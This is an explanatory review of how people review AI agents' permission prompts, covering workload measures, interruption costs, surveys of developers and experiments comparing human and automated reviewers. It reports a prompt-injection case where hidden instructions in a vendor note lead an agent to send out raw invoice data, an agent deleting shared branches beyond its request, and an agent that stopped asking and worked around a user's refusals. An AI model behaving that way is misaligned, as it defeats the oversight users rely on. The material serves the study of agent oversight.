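# The mental cost of reviewing AI agents' actions, and whether AI help with permission decisions reduces it

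## What a user reviewing an agent's actions has to decide

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, use the term for systems that combine a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with other software to run external tools. A coding agent edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer; other agents search inboxes, share documents or send messages. For each action, the model writes a tool call that gives the exact details, such as the text of a command or the recipient of a message, and the surrounding software executes it. Before executing the call, the software can show a permission prompt, which pauses the agent until the user allows or denies the call.

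Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a fairly typical permission prompt. The example in Anthropic's documentation shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command (`npm test`) and four possible answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin this way; yes, and hand further approvals to an automatic check; and no. The user can add a comment to a plain yes or no, so they can deny an action and explain what to do instead. "Don't ask again" turns an answer about one action into a standing rule. Standing rules decide in advance whether to allow a whole class of actions, ask each time or never permit them. Many commands that only read data, such as those that list files, run without a prompt.

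### One request to delete branches

Programmers use Git to track versions of their code. A branch in Git is a named line of work, stored as a pointer to the latest saved version on that line. A programmer has local branches on their own machine, and the team has remote branches on a shared server, where colleagues pick up each other's work.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. Suppose the agent had instead stopped at a permission prompt with the description "Remove stale branches" and the command `git push origin --delete` followed by fourteen branch names. To decide well whether to approve the command, the user would have to make several judgements, and the prompt contains the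 information needed for only some of them.

The user must first work out what the command does. The description omits that the branches are on the server, so the user has to learn this from the command. That requires knowing that "origin" is Git's default name for the server a project was copied from, and that `push`, which normally uploads work, deletes it from the server when followed by `--delete`. An experienced Git user understands this in a second or two, but a user who gave the job to an agent because Git confuses them may not work it out at all. Review is harder when the agent writes the same deletion into a script and asks to run the script, because the deletion is no longer visible in the command and the user has to open the file to learn what they are approving.

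The user also has to decide whether they authorised the action. "Clean up old branches" doesn't specify which branches (local or remote), how old, or whose, and the user may have meant only the clutter on their own laptop. An action that goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised is overreach, and Anthropic describes two ways this can happen without the agent intending harm. An overeager agent understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve. An agent can also make an honest mistake about how far an action reaches, for instance by treating someone else's branch as its own. The command looks the same in both cases. Anthropic's automatic check treats whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A human reviewer authorises the action by approving it, so they can decide what they want now without reconstructing what they meant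 an hour ago. They do need to ask whether the permission is theirs to give, and for a colleague's branch it may not be.

Whether the action can be undone determines how much harm a wrong approval would do. According to *Remote Branches*, a chapter of the handbook on Git's website, a deleted remote branch is often easy to recover, because the command only removes the pointer and the server generally keeps the data until a periodic clean-up. Anthropic's description of this deletion as irreversible is therefore somewhat too strong. But somebody has to notice the loss before the clean-up runs, and the person most likely to notice is a colleague who never saw the prompt.

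Finally, the user has to judge the earlier steps, including how the agent arrived at these fourteen names. Listing branches only reads data, so the agent could do it without asking, and the user may never have looked at the list or the pattern. The list may also be out of date, because Git's local record shows the server's branches as they were at the last contact, and a branch that looked finished then may have had a week of new work since. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) separates local violations, which are evident from the proposed call and its details, from cumulative ones, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the call to what came before. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into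 a file, and some steps later the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The user should refuse, even though the recipient is approved, the file name is unremarkable and nothing else in the prompt is wrong.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes whether the relevant cues are accessible to a person from whether the person can detect them. The word "origin" is accessible but easy to overlook. The pattern behind the fourteen names is out of sight, somewhere in the session's history. There may be no record of whether a colleague still needs one of the branches, in which case the user can only find out by asking.

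### Cognitive load and its measures

Cognitive load here means the mental effort a task takes, though Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, found no definition that the field universally accepts. Darejeh, Marcus and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing*, use a distinction from learning theory between intrinsic load, which comes from the complexity of the task, and extraneous load, which comes from how a design presents it. In the branch decision, understanding that a deletion on the server affects the whole team is intrinsic load. Scrolling back through two hundred lines of output to find the pattern is extraneous load, which a better prompt could remove without changing the decision.

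The most common questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart of NASA's Ames Research Center developed in the 1980s. People rate a task on six scales (mental demand, physical demand, time demand, performance, effort and frustration), and NASA's standard scoring takes a weighted average. Many studies skip the weights and report a "raw" score. A higher score means more load. People fill in the form from memory after the task, so a brief struggle with one prompt out of thirty may barely affect their ratings. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, also warned that people mean different things by workload, so one person's rating may reflect the difficulty of the task and another's the effort they put in. They also thought comparisons between different types of task were not generally meaningful, because people are unlikely to remember specific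 examples of low, medium and high workload to use as a fixed scale. For example, scores of 40 for both approving commands and driving a car do not show that the two are equally tiring.

Decision time is easier to collect but harder to interpret. Darejeh and colleagues point out that experience, motivation and fatigue all change it. A long time can mean that the task overloads people or that it fails to hold their attention. Two seconds on the branch prompt could come from an expert who saw the problem at once or from someone who pressed Enter without reading. Decision time also leaves out the time it takes to resume the interrupted work.

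Dual-task experiments measure how a task affects other work. A participant does the main task while also doing a simple second one, such as tapping once a second or responding when a shape changes colour. If the tapping slows, the main task is taking up more of the person's capacity. This method tracks load moment by moment, which a questionnaire at the end cannot do, but the second task can disturb the first. *A Current View on Dual-Task Paradigms and Their Limitations* (Esmaeili Bijarsari, 2021) also notes a lack of standard procedures, so results from different laboratories are hard to compare. Researchers could study permission prompts more naturally by giving people work of their own, having an agent interrupt them, and measuring how much the work suffers.

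Longo and colleagues recommend combining kinds of measure because each captures only part of the workload. But none of the three kinds measures whether the user's answer was right, so a user who approves every request without reading it would probably look good on all of them, with low workload ratings, fast answers and little disturbance to other work.

### Scoring the answers

Evaluating the decisions of a reviewer, whether human or model, requires separate rates for harmful and legitimate actions. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer blocks. The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer allows, or one minus the catch rate. The false-block rate is the share of legitimate actions that the reviewer blocks. Hossain and colleagues pair the unsafe approval rate with the rate of legitimate approvals because an interface can reduce unsafe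 approvals just by making people reject everything.

Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, conceals most of this when harmful actions are rare. Take 100 requests, of which 5 are harmful. Reviewer A blocks 1 harmful request and 1 legitimate one, which leaves 95 correct answers. Reviewer B blocks 4 harmful requests and 4 legitimate ones, which also leaves 95. Both are 95% accurate, though A let through four of the five harmful actions and B only one. (A user who approved all 100 unread would score 95% as well.)

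How often reviewers block requests is only part of how they differ. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology about decisions on uncertain evidence, separates a reviewer's sensitivity from their criterion. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes the theory as a framework for human oversight of AI. In this framework, each request seems more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Harmful requests seem more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the groups, which determines how well the reviewer can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer starts to say no.

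With $H$ for the catch rate and $F$ for the false-block rate, the formulas that Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use for the two quantities are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A larger $d'$ means better discrimination. A larger $c$ means that the reviewer wants more evidence before blocking, and so tends to approve.

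Reviewer C is no better than Reviewer A at telling the requests apart, but has decided to be strict and blocks enough of them to catch four of the five.

| Reviewer | Harmful blocked (of 5) | Legitimate blocked (of 95) | Accuracy | Catch rate | False-block rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 95% | 20% | 1% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 95% | 80% | 4% | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 4 | 25 | 74% | 80% | 26% | 1.5 | −0.1 |

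B and C have the same catch rate, but C blocks 25 legitimate actions and B blocks only 4. Half of B's refusals are justified, compared with about one in seven of C's. In the branch example, a user who learns to check each name for recent work by colleagues has gained sensitivity, while one who starts refusing every command that contains `--delete` has only moved the criterion. These figures are rough because there are only five harmful requests, so one different answer shifts the catch rate by 20 percentage points. $z$ would also be infinite for a reviewer who caught none or all of them, which researchers usually handle by adding half a case to each count.

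Moving the criterion can still be the right thing to do. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard rule for where it should lie. Adapted to permission requests, the rule is to block when the evidence is more than $\beta^*$ times as likely to come from a harmful request as from a legitimate one, where

$$\beta^* = \frac{\text{share legitimate}}{\text{share harmful}} \times \frac{\text{stakes of a legitimate request}}{\text{stakes of a harmful request}}$$

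and the stakes are the value of a right answer plus the cost of a wrong one. With 95 legitimate requests to 5 harmful ones, the first fraction is 19. If the stakes were equal, a sensible reviewer would wave through anything short of strong evidence of harm. If a harmful action mattered 19 times as much, any evidence that favoured harm, however slightly, would justify a no. So frequent approval is not by itself a sign of carelessness. It also becomes clear why it matters whether the deleted branches can be recovered: the answer changes how suspicious the user ought to be.

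### Where AI can take part

AI can enter this decision at four points, which leave the user with progressively less to do.

The AI can gather the relevant evidence for the user. In the permission prompt, it might list that the fourteen branches are on the shared server, that three of them contain work by other people from the past week, and that the user's request did not mention the server. The user still judges the action but has less to look up.

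An AI helper can recommend allowing or denying a command ("Deny: this affects shared branches") and leave the decision to the user. The user then has to assess both the command and the advice. They can err by following wrong advice, which is overreliance, or by ignoring correct advice, which is under-reliance.

AI can filter permission requests through an automatic check that settles the ones that look clear and passes the rest to the user, which is called escalation. For example, a deletion might reach the user while forty routine file edits do not. Standing rules can do part of this sorting without any AI.

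An automated reviewer is a model that allows or blocks tool calls in the user's place, as in Claude Code's auto mode. The user may learn of a branch deletion only afterwards, or never.

All four could reduce load, but a reduction in load has to be judged together with the user's performance. Hart and Staveland define workload as the burden on a person of reaching a particular level of performance, so if load and the catch rate both fall, the user may just be doing less of the job. For example, a recommendation could halve the time spent on each prompt because it points the user to the right detail, or because the user has stopped looking at the command. Measuring time alone wouldn't distinguish between the two.

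Suppose a filter sends the user 20 of the 100 requests, including 4 of the 5 harmful ones, and allows the other 80. The user answers a fifth as many prompts, though these may be harder to judge. Even a perfect reviewer could catch at most 80% of the harmful actions, because the filter has already allowed one of them. If the user blocks 3 of the 4 harmful requests they see, the overall catch rate is 60%. That would be a large gain for someone who used to perform like Reviewer A and a loss for someone who performed like Reviewer B.

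Mental load and decision quality affect each other over time. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many permission prompts. Where it occurs, fewer prompts might leave the user more alert for those that remain. How much it matters depends on how many prompts users face and how much effort each one takes.

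## What reviewing costs in time, interruption and mental effort

Time is the easiest of these costs to estimate. Each permission prompt takes time to answer, and a user who was doing something else then needs time to get back into it. Let $N$ be the number of prompts, $d$ the average time to decide, and $r$ the average time lost in resuming the interrupted work. The total cost is

$$T = N \times (d + r)$$

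Two experiments suggest values for $d$. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants spent 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median time for a conventional prompt was 16 seconds. Participants in both experiments had no other work to return to, so neither gives a value for $r$.

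### Getting back to work after a prompt

Psychologists who study interruptions measure the resumption lag, the time between the end of an interruption and the person's next action in the original task. In *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008), 12 students programmed a simulated video recorder by clicking buttons. Every few seconds the screen switched to another task, in which they followed a moving aeroplane symbol with the mouse for 3, 8 or 13 seconds. They took an average of 1.55 seconds to make the next click after an interruption, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks when they worked undisturbed, so each interruption delayed the next click by about 0.6 seconds on average.

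A second experiment used interruptions of up to 58 seconds. The lag rose quickly at first and then levelled off, closely following the curve

$$\text{lag in milliseconds} = 1032 + 189.4 \ln t$$

where $t$ is the length of the interruption in seconds. The curve gives a lag of 1.43 seconds after an 8-second interruption and 1.56 seconds after a 16-second one, so a slower decision barely adds to the resumption time. Monk and colleagues explain the shape by the way people forget: the memory of what they were about to do fades fast in the first seconds and slowly after that. Demanding interruptions lengthened the lag, because they left people less capacity to keep the next step in mind. Reading an unfamiliar command is probably more demanding than following an aeroplane symbol.

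Other laboratory results are of a similar size. *Opportune moments for task interruptions* reports about half a second of lost time, varying somewhat with when the interruption came. In *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning*, people took 2.1 seconds to resume a procedure after short interruptions and 4.2 seconds after long ones. But these tasks consist of brief, practised steps, and in the video recorder experiment the computer put the cursor back where it had been. Someone halfway through working out why a program fails has more to reconstruct. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2018), a study of how developers switch tasks, cites Parnin and Rugaber's analysis of 86 programmers, who resumed only a small percentage of interrupted tasks in less than a minute. Resuming work after a typical permission prompt probably takes less time than that, because the prompt takes only a few seconds and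 often appears on the screen where the programmer is already working.

None of these researchers measured how long people take to resume work after a permission prompt, so any value of $r$ is an assumption. The table shows the time lost to 60 prompts at three values of $r$. The 10 seconds in the middle row is a guess for ordinary computer work.

| Assumed resumption time | 60 prompts at 8 seconds each | 60 prompts at 16 seconds each |
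|---|---|---|
| 0.6 seconds (simple laboratory task) | 9 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 10 seconds (guess for ordinary work) | 18 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 60 seconds (interrupted programming) | 68 minutes | 76 minutes |

The resumption time affects which kind of help would save the most time. With 8-second decisions and a 10-second resumption time, an aid that halved the decision time would save 4 of the 18 minutes, while a filter that halved the number of prompts would save 9, provided the remaining prompts were no harder to judge. If resuming took only 0.6 seconds, both would save about 4 minutes.

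The formula also assumes that every prompt interrupts other work. A user who only watches the agent has no other work to resume, and one who answers five waiting prompts in a row resumes only once. By contrast, a software practitioner quoted below complained of having to click something every 10 seconds. At that rate, someone who needs 8 seconds to decide and 10 to resume would never get back to their own work.

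### Mistakes, waiting and several agents

Interruptions can also cause mistakes, which the formula leaves out. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) gave 300 students a task with seven steps in a fixed order, which they remembered with the help of the word UNRAVEL. At each step they answered a simple question about a letter and a digit on the screen. Every so often an interruption required them to type a few characters before continuing. After interruptions that averaged 4.4 seconds, the students did the wrong step 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% otherwise. Interruptions of 2.8 seconds, about as long as a single step, raised the rate from 2.0% to 4.3%.

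The students took only 0.3 seconds longer after the 4.4-second interruptions and showed no measurable delay after the shorter ones. They answered the individual questions as accurately as before, so they had lost their place in the sequence, apparently without noticing. At the higher error rate, 60 interruptions would produce two or three extra mistakes of this kind. Programmers might make fewer, because a half-edited file shows where they stopped, while the screen in this experiment did not. But if a programmer forgets to update one of several files, finding the fault could take longer than answering all the prompts. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* notes in its summary of earlier research that people also often forget to return to the original task at all.

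Reviewing can also take attention between prompts. An agent may stop at any moment, so the user has to keep checking on it or accept that it will sometimes sit idle. A request that takes 8 seconds to answer can hold up the agent for 20 minutes if it appears just after the user has left for lunch. The delay takes no mental effort while the user is away, but wanting to avoid it can keep them watching the screen.

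Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied what watching an agent work involves. They used Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites through the same buttons and forms as a person. The test websites contained dark patterns, deceptive designs such as a pre-ticked consent box. The 22 participants each did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator doing eight others. They could pause a recording, let it run on to signal approval, or skip the rest to signal disagreement.

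Participants avoided 10 of the 16 dark patterns more often when they supervised the agent than when they worked alone, and 2 less often. The other 4 deceived nobody in either condition. For harmful default settings, the avoidance rate rose from 33% to 80%. Part of the improvement came from caution, because people often stopped a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. Tang and colleagues don't report how often people stopped legitimate tasks this way.

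Supervising the agent also narrowed what people looked at, an effect called attentional tunnelling. Several participants admitted looking only at the product or browser tab the agent chose, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." When asked whether they had noticed a dark pattern, participants said no in 66% of cases when supervising the agent and 59% when working alone. This is a small difference in a small study, but it fits the interviews.

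The interface itself added load. One panel showed the agent's written plan and another its actions. Eight participants described switching back and forth between them and often missing actions, and thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. These findings come from interviews, and Tang and colleagues did not use a workload scale such as the NASA-TLX, so the size of the extra load is unknown. Participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order, but between such requests they mostly accepted what it did. This supports having some prompts, since a well-placed one can alert the user to look closely.

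With several agents, prompts add up and interrupt one another. If three agents each need an answer every two minutes, and each answer takes 16 seconds to decide and another 10 to resume work, the user loses 78 of every 120 seconds. Meanwhile, the other agents keep working, so what the user knows about their work goes out of date. *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions* describes an experiment in which people tracked several moving dots on a screen. The longer an interruption lasted, the fewer dots they identified correctly. After 30 seconds they averaged 2.5 correct answers, when guessing would have given 2.1.

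People may not notice a gradual increase in context switching. *Evolving with AI* (2026) combined a survey with activity logs from developers. In the survey, 53% of respondents said AI tools had not changed how often they switched context, and 26% said they now switched more. In the logs, context switches increased by about 6 per month among AI users and decreased by about 8 among non-users. The study covers AI tools in general, and permission prompts may have contributed little to the increase.

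### Lighter work, demanding supervision

Surveys are better suited to finding out which parts of supervision people find hard. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They recruited respondents in August and September 2026 through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, which supplies paid research participants. About half of the respondents used agents daily, and almost two-thirds lived in the United States.

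Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 submissions. They removed 122 for reasons such as missing answers, duplication or failed attention checks. They then removed 251 from the social media group because the respondents had finished in under 13 minutes, and 7 more after reading suspicious cases by hand. The time limit may have excluded some honest people who answer quickly, but it excluded nobody from Prolific, and the main results pointed the same way in both groups.

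Of the developers, 83% agreed that agents reduced their workload, and 72% agreed that agents reduced the mental effort their tasks required. But 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. Half of all respondents reported both a lighter workload and at least five such activities.

These answers need not conflict. An agent can save a developer four hours of writing code and leave them with one hour of close reading, which is less work in total but harder per hour. Some developers may also overestimate the time saved. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment with early-2025 AI tools in which experienced developers took 19% longer with the tools but believed they had worked faster.

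Developers most often gave a rating of highly demanding to checking and making sense of code they had not written themselves (59%), keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents (58%), and coping with doubt about whether the output was correct and complete (57%). Fewer gave that rating to "handling approval requests and other interruptions", another of the ten activities. An aid that only made prompts quicker to answer would therefore leave much of the mental effort of supervision in place. The activities overlap, though, because a user sometimes has to know about earlier changes to judge the action in a prompt.

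Demanding supervision may also affect which code people approve. Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were somewhat more likely to agree, as were those who found it harder to monitor agents while doing other tasks. Both correlations are weak (0.22 and 0.24, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and a survey taken at one time can't establish which came first. Approving code they don't understand may make later interruptions harder for developers to deal with, because they know less about what the agent is doing.

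### How users reduce the effort

Users can shorten the decision time in the formula by looking less closely, and many do. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved each of seven types of agent action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share was 21% for reading sensitive files, such as those containing passwords, and 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

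Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy use could lead people both to hear of more incidents and to approve more quickly. These approvals were not necessarily wrong, because a quick yes is reasonable for a familiar, harmless command.

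In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how people choose what to check. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. They recruited through their own contacts, social media and online forums, so people with strong views on agents may be overrepresented.

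The interviewees mostly understood an agent through what they could see, such as changed files, logs and the reasoning it displayed. They were less sure how it decided what to do, when it would ask for permission and where their data went. One said it was impossible to tell what an agent was doing through its sub-agents, the helpers it starts to work in parallel. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, but 63% sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed. Most (58%) wanted a permanent record of the agent's activity, but more information would not necessarily resolve these doubts, because 42% said they sometimes stopped reading its reasoning early or skipped it because they lacked time, were tired or had too much information.

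With this partial view, practitioners judge a request by its scope, its risk, whether it fits the task and where the agent is running. Almost all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access. About four in five were more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment or when the access had clear limits. Willingness fell for 69% when the agent asked to delete files and for 67% when the request did not match the task. Sixty-two percent would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrator rights. A standing rule could enforce limits like these without asking the user each time.

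Users can also use these criteria to decide which requests need less attention. About three-quarters said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% did so for requests they had not expected. Forty-eight percent said they read permission requests carefully, while 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. In a separate question about permissions in general, 70% said they paid close attention. The higher figure may partly reflect how people like to see themselves, and the true share who read each request carefully could be lower than 48%.

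Repetition and deadlines weaken this scrutiny. A third of the respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee who read and manually answered each request called it "exhausting", and another said that frequent prompts defeated the purpose of using an agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after a series of similar requests. These findings fit approval fatigue, though growing trust in a reliable agent would also make people less careful. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers not to treat repeated approval as evidence of what a user wants, since it may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver.

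Refusing requests can also create more work. After one interviewee refused several, the agent stopped asking and carried on in another way. To find out whether the new approach still respected the limits they had set, the interviewee would have had to inspect what the agent had done since.

Under enough time pressure, people may stop reviewing altogether. One interviewee with three hours to deliver described letting the agent generate the code, testing it without reading anything, and shipping it if it worked. Testing can catch broken code, but it probably wouldn't reveal that the agent had sent a confidential file to the wrong person while writing it.

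## How many harmful actions users miss, and why repetition makes it worse

Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). In March, Anthropic had reported 93%. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but sees such a high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

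The approval rate alone can't show whether they do. If 3 in 100 requests were harmful, a user who blocked exactly those three would approve 97%. If 1 in 1,000 were harmful, a user could let every harmful action through and still approve 97%, because all the rejected requests would be legitimate ones. With $p$ for the share of requests that are harmful, $H$ for the catch rate and $F$ for the false-block rate,

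$$\text{approval rate} = 1 - pH - (1-p)F$$

When one request in a thousand is harmful ($p = 0.001$), catching every harmful action instead of none lowers the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points. The rate then depends almost entirely on how often users reject legitimate requests, which they may do for reasons unrelated to safety, such as knowing a quicker way to do the job.

The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. Users may have become less attentive, the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, or the users who objected most often may have stopped using manual prompts. Both figures date from when manual prompts were the default, but Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a page of the Claude Code documentation, lists auto mode as the built-in default in recent versions.

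### Rejected plans and broad rules

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. But a plan for a new feature gives users far more to disagree with than a request to run the tests, and rejecting a plan is an ordinary way to get a better one. The gap is therefore evidence that users are willing to push back when they are paying attention, but it doesn't measure how many prompts they leave unread.

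Many users also avoid permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that allows some commands in Bash, which the agent uses to run shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command, and that another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python. Allowing Python is almost as broad as allowing every command, because a Python program can also delete files or send data. If both percentages refer to all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. 62% of users had used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode.

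These figures suggest more strongly than the approval rate does that people find the prompts not worth answering, but they don't show how well people would answer them. The 62% includes anyone who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless test command, and skipping prompts can be sensible when the agent works in an isolated environment. Some users may also have switched from answering prompts to interrupting the agent when they see a problem. Wu and colleagues cite usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. Still, they found in their own survey that even developers who carefully review an agent's code often approve its actions without close review.

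### One dangerous command per tester

To measure directly what share of harmful actions users catch, researchers need actions they know are harmful. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study, which took place in an environment set up for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, a "clearly dangerous" command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

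The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated reviewer in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the automated reviewer allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
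|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The automated reviewer caught 800 commands that the testers missed, and the testers caught 6 that it missed, a difference too large to be explained by chance. The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second check. They caught 5% of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If either could have stopped a command, 943 would have been stopped, 6 more than with the automated reviewer alone and a gain of less than one percentage point. More attentive people might have added more.

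The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in people reviewing an agent, but it compares different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when that command appeared, or how many testers were in each group. If the testers who reached 50 prompts had been approving fastest all along, the drop would overstate the effect of repetition.

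Even early in a session, participants missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue from the session itself can explain only a small part of the misses. Participants may also not have read the prompts from the start, not have expected danger in a test environment, or not have understood the commands. Whether they understood the commands is unclear from Anthropic's article, because it doesn't list the commands and calls the participants professional testers in the text but developers in a chart caption.

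The testers had none of their own files or colleagues' work to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be on a real project. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful, although people who believe they are in a coding study have reason to concentrate on the code. The company also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the experiment to support making auto mode the default. But even if working on their own projects had tripled the testers' catch rate, it would have been 41%, less than half the automated reviewer's.

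A more serious omission is the false-block rate, which Anthropic doesn't report for either the testers or the automated reviewer in this experiment. A reviewer can catch 89% of harmful actions by blocking almost everything. Without the testers' false-block rate, we can't separate their sensitivity from their criterion. If they rejected 3% of legitimate prompts, the same rate at which Claude Code users reject all prompts, their $d'$ would be about 0.8, and they could barely tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. If they rejected only 0.5%, their $d'$ would be about 1.5, the same as Reviewer A's in the earlier example, and more of their misses would come from reluctance to reject prompts.

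In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that 11% of the harmful actions would still have gone ahead, and he asks for more independent confirmation of the article's separate claims about attacks through hidden instructions.

### A game in which a third of the commands are threats

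People did much better in a browser game that told them to look for danger. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs. Players approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure, and about 34% of the commands were threats. The average player missed a third of the threats, compared with 86% for Anthropic's testers.

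This is informal data from people who chose to play, some of whom came from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The players may know more about security than most users of coding agents, and they knew what the game was testing. The game also used different commands from Anthropic's, and a run lasted only about ten decisions. So the difference between the two miss rates can't be attributed to any one cause. Comparisons within the game are more useful because the same sort of player faced every command.

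| Kind of threat | Example | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | Deleting everything on the machine | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Planting a scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Installing a package with a deceptively misspelt name | 33.4% |
| Access beyond the task | Reading a file of cloud passwords | 35.0% |

Players missed `npm run analyze` more often than any other threat, approving it 64.7% of the time. The command runs whatever script the project has saved as "analyze". In the game, that script sent a report to an outside server. The agent's history showed the full script just above the prompt, but many players apparently judged the command by its familiar name. Across three commands of this type, players missed the threat 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to send out data or run outside code.

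Players who caught every threat often blocked many safe commands too. About 35% of players caught every threat they saw, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Players blocked `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time, although it only deletes files that the next build will recreate. At the other extreme, 7% of players approved everything. The right answer was sometimes debatable. For example, 46% approved a command that displays the user's shell settings, which is harmless unless the user keeps passwords there. Some approvals counted as misses may therefore have been correct for the player's own computer.

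Miss rates fell over the first few commands of a run and rose again towards the end, even after Wauters removed the players who had blocked everything. Wauters suggests that players may have rushed to fit in extra commands before time ran out. Fatigue could also explain the rise, but it seems less likely because ten commands is not many to get tired of.

### Habituation to repeated warnings

Psychologists call the decrease in response to a repeated stimulus habituation. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes how it might work with computer warnings. A person forms a mental model of a warning on first seeing it. The brain then unconsciously compares later warnings with this model, and if one looks similar, the person relies on the model and pays less attention to the warning. Permission prompts seem well suited to producing this effect, because the layout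 stays the same and only the command changes.

Vance and colleagues tested the effect over three weeks with students who installed apps on their own Android phones. Each weekday, the students chose three of ten apps from an online store, installed them and ranked them. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students not to install any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these rules before they started. The researchers ran the store but told the students they had no connection with it. They had made sure the apps were safe.

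The analysis covered 102 students and 7,248 warnings, about a third of them for risky apps. For 55 of the students, the warning always looked the same. For the other 47, it kept changing among 16 designs, half of them animated. Both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps at first. After three weeks, the students with the unchanging design rejected 55%, and those with the changing design rejected 76%.

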